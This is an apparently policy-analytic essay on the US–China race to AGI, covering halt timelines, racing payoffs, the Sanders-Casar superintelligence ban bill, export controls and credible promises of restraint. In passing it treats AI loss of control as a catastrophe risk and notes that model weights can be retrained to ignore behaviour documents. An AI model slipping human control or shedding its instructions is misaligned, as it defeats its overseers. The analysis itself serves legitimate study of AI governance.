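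A halt could be temporary. If the follower working alone moves at 40 per cent of the leader's speed, a leader that stopped for four years and then resumed at its old speed would draw level after about 75 months and reach the decisive capability after 84. But the follower would be copying again by then and would arrive at almost the same time, so the leader would have lost its original eight-month lead. The leader would be behind for more than five years, from about month 8 to month 75, and would have to trust that its rival couldn't do anything terrible with a temporary lead. It would also need to keep its engineers, some of whom might leave to work in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi, which would make *g* larger.

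The main reason to doubt the example is that AI increasingly helps to build AI, so the follower could speed up. If its speed tripled halfway between the old frontier and the decisive capability, it would reach that capability after 68 months instead of 98. Nobody knows what *g* is for China. Its shortage of chips suggests that *g* is low, but its record of doing a lot with few chips suggests that *g* is higher.

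Overtaking a leader that had stopped advancing wouldn't be decisive by itself. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a country may need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, not just one, to dominate them. It cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose history of earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that armies are slow to turn such advances into dominance and that large numbers of weapons, such as drones, matter more. If they are right, AGI would add less to China's military power than Aschenbrenner feared. But China's enormous manufacturing industry would matter more, and racing to AGI would do little to counter it.

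### Is losing worse than the risks of racing?

Racing is worth its risks only if

$$\Delta a \times A > \Delta c \times C$$

where Δ*a* is how much racing lowers the chance of an authoritarian victory, *A* is how bad that victory would be, Δ*c* is how much racing raises the chance of a catastrophe such as loss of control, and *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing lowers the chance of an authoritarian victory from 40 to 15 per cent and raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent. Racing is then the better choice if an authoritarian victory is at least 40 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. If racing lowers the chance of an authoritarian victory by only 10 points, the victory has to be just as bad as the catastrophe.

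For most people, human extinction would be much worse than Chinese dominance. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that an AI-backed tyranny might be far worse than the dictatorships we know because it might never end. People who care mostly about the distant future could reasonably consider such a tyranny roughly as bad as extinction. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator inside the United States, and any chance of this reduces the benefit of racing.

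Even if democracies halt, a catastrophe is still possible, because whoever carries on might also lose control of their AI. This is a reason to race if democracies would be much more careful than China. But that difference may shrink under pressure, since a government that is racing has already committed to putting speed first.

*Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to think Δ*c* is large. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of ability before something stronger replaces it. Many safety methods work by detecting that a system is dangerous, which achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Even perfect control over AI would deal with only one of the five dangers the paper lists. The others are deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of shocks that ends in social collapse, and a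 gradual handover of power to machines because anyone who doesn't use them falls behind. Better engineering wouldn't fix most of these. They need laws, treaties and public debate, which take time.

Advocates of racing answer that safety researchers need the newest models to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing AI development would slow safety work too. This is probably true of some technical work, but it is a stronger reason to build new models carefully than to build them before rivals do.

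### Does racing make their success less likely?

*Against racing to AGI* starts with payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept, then revises them twice. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
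| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The paper concludes from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the narrow sense that racing isn't better in every case. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Since racing is never worse and sometimes better, the table doesn't give a country a reason to hold back.

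The case for restraint therefore depends on two other claims in the paper, that cooperation brings extra benefits and that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. To apply the second claim to the last row of the table, let *h* be the chance that the rival holds back if we do, and *r* the chance that it holds back if we race. Holding back is worth 3*h* and racing is worth 1 + 2*r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, holding back is better only when *h* is above about 47 per cent, so American restraint would have to more than double the chance that China holds back.

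*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on the case where China would race regardless, because it considers such certainty unrealistic. But people who say that authoritarian regimes would "simply keep going" mean exactly this case. If they are right, *h* and *r* are both zero and racing comes out ahead, unless extinction is so much worse than a rival's victory that it lowers the payoff from a mutual race below zero. The paper mentions that possibility in a footnote, though it could reverse the conclusion.

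Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues that talk of a race may help create one. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which both papers cite, he looked at public statements, investment and the concentration of resources in China, and found no support for the view that the country was racing to AGI. He called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with money at stake.

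American officials do talk about a race. In September 2026, in the week of Xi's visit to Washington, Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A Chinese adviser could cite that remark to argue for a larger AI budget. But China had already set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI, and some of its companies openly pursue superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is good reason to doubt that China is already racing, but it can't show that China would stay out of a race if America stopped talking about one.

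Racing can also help a rival more directly, by producing discoveries that spies can steal. As long as American companies are at level two or three on the security scale, some American spending on speed will probably speed up China too. Aschenbrenner saw this problem and wanted the companies to tighten their security urgently. Better security would serve his aim more than extra speed would, and a country could improve security without racing.

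### If only dictatorships were building

If the democracies stopped working on superintelligence and only authoritarian states continued, China would, on present evidence, be alone at the frontier. So the authoritarian states would not check one another in AI as the great powers did in the nuclear age. Russia, the United States, Britain and France could still deter a Chinese attack with their nuclear warheads, and the democracies would still have all the AI they had built before they stopped.

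If a second authoritarian state reached the frontier, domination by the first would be less likely, but a second programme could also go wrong. If each programme independently had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 per cent. The two governments might also prefer to divide the world between them, as Hitler and Stalin tried to do in eastern Europe.

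The danger of war would probably come from the weaker side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that states that are losing ground may hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Russia would be in that position as China pulled ahead. AI is also hard to count, unlike missiles or aircraft, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. Stopping model training wouldn't keep the democracies out of a nuclear war between their neighbours.

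On the other hand, the American companies that Chinese developers most want to catch would be gone. China might feel able to slow down once it was comfortably ahead. Whether it used the time well would depend partly on how much its engineers knew about safety, and a democracy that had stopped could still help with that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its enemy to lose control of a superintelligence, so democracies would have good reason to share their safety research. But their researchers could work only on older American models and whatever models China chose to publish.

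### The American bill to ban superintelligence

A US bill would impose something close to a unilateral halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026, during Xi's visit. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty." The summary defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI.

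*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who supports an AI agency and is open to a pause, opposed the bill as soon as its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "a guarantee of leaving the US behind." He did not name China, but no other country is close enough to overtake the United States soon.

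Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the worry about China, since the law wouldn't apply to foreign companies at all.

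The bill addresses that worry better than Casar did. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using measures such as export controls to prevent its development abroad. In the example above, cutting off chips might reduce the follower's speed from 40 to 25 per cent of the leader's, delaying its arrival by another four and a half years. Export controls are most useful to a country that has stopped its own development, because its rival then has no new models to copy to make up for the missing chips.

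A more serious problem is how much existing AI the bill would forbid. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If a court agreed, American companies would have to stop improving their best models and get rid of them. China would then start level with the United States or ahead of it, and the United States would find it much harder to resume development.

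Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he hopes some Republicans would support. It would leave most useful AI legal and target the step that most worries safety researchers. But a country that gave up AI's help with AI research while China kept it could quickly lose its lead. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

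### Between racing and stopping

How well each policy works depends mostly on why the rival is building.

| American policy | If China builds mainly out of fear | If China builds mainly for gain |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Gives China more reason to hurry | Keeps China behind, unless it copies or steals the results |
| Export controls | Slow China but look hostile | Slow China |
| Unilateral safety rules | Reassure China a little | Use up part of the American lead |
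| A halt if others halt | Could stop both, if each can check the other | China refuses or cheats, so both keep building |
| A promise not to abuse a lead | Makes China less afraid | Has little effect |

Racing looks best if China wants the benefits of winning and can't easily steal the technology. Export controls slow China whichever of its motives is stronger, so they are the safest choice for someone who can't tell. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, so their effect will probably fade, and they make it harder to persuade Beijing that America only wants everyone to be careful.

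Unilateral safety rules threaten a country's lead less than people often assume. If the United States is eight months ahead and spends two months testing each new model, it is still six months ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead to allow time for this kind of caution. Other countries may also copy rules and methods that work, especially if the United States shares the methods freely. The rules seriously threaten the lead only when it is very short, or when AI is improving so fast that two months is a long time.

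A conditional halt avoids the main objection to the Sanders-Casar bill because the United States would stop only if China did. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for a more modest agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards. But with any conditional offer, each side can wait for the other to act first, and compliance would have to be verified on a scale nobody has yet tried.

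Marcus prefers a different condition, taken from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Developers could build more capable general systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. Under that rule, an American company could move ahead as soon as it had solved the safety problem, whatever China was doing. But if the problem turned out to be very hard, the rule would amount to a unilateral halt.

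### Promising not to abuse a lead

If China builds partly because it fears what America would do with superintelligence, the United States could try to reduce that fear without giving up its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how it might convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They mainly aim to avert a preventive attack on the United States, but they add that the same fear could push foreign governments to develop AI recklessly.

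They see two main obstacles. A promise that binds America today may not bind it once AI has made it far more powerful, because penalties that look large now might look trivial by then. The American government could also change its mind or be voted out, so China would have to trust presidents who haven't been elected yet.

Most ordinary ways of showing good faith run into the first obstacle. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from crushing its rivals and lose 20 in reputation from breaking a public promise. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. Spending 50 today on a goodwill gesture is no better, because the money is gone whatever the government does later, and an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to keep its rivals calm in the meantime.

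A penalty works only if it is larger than the gain and falls only on a government that breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. In this example, chips worth 150 would be enough. But a country with superintelligence might be able to take the chips back by force, or might be so rich that losing them wouldn't matter.

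Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. These steps are cheaper and could start sooner, but neither would convince a suspicious government by itself. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train it to ignore such instructions, and foreign inspectors couldn't rule out a second, secret model. Patell and Guest hope several weak measures together might be enough.

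They are more optimistic when they drop the assumption that everyone knows America is about to become all-powerful. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States is close to it, or that Washington would want to destroy them. The promise then only has to sway a close decision and last until China catches up or finds another defence. Aschenbrenner's deal therefore seems badly timed, because he would offer to leave China alone once America was certain to win, when Beijing would have the least reason to believe him.
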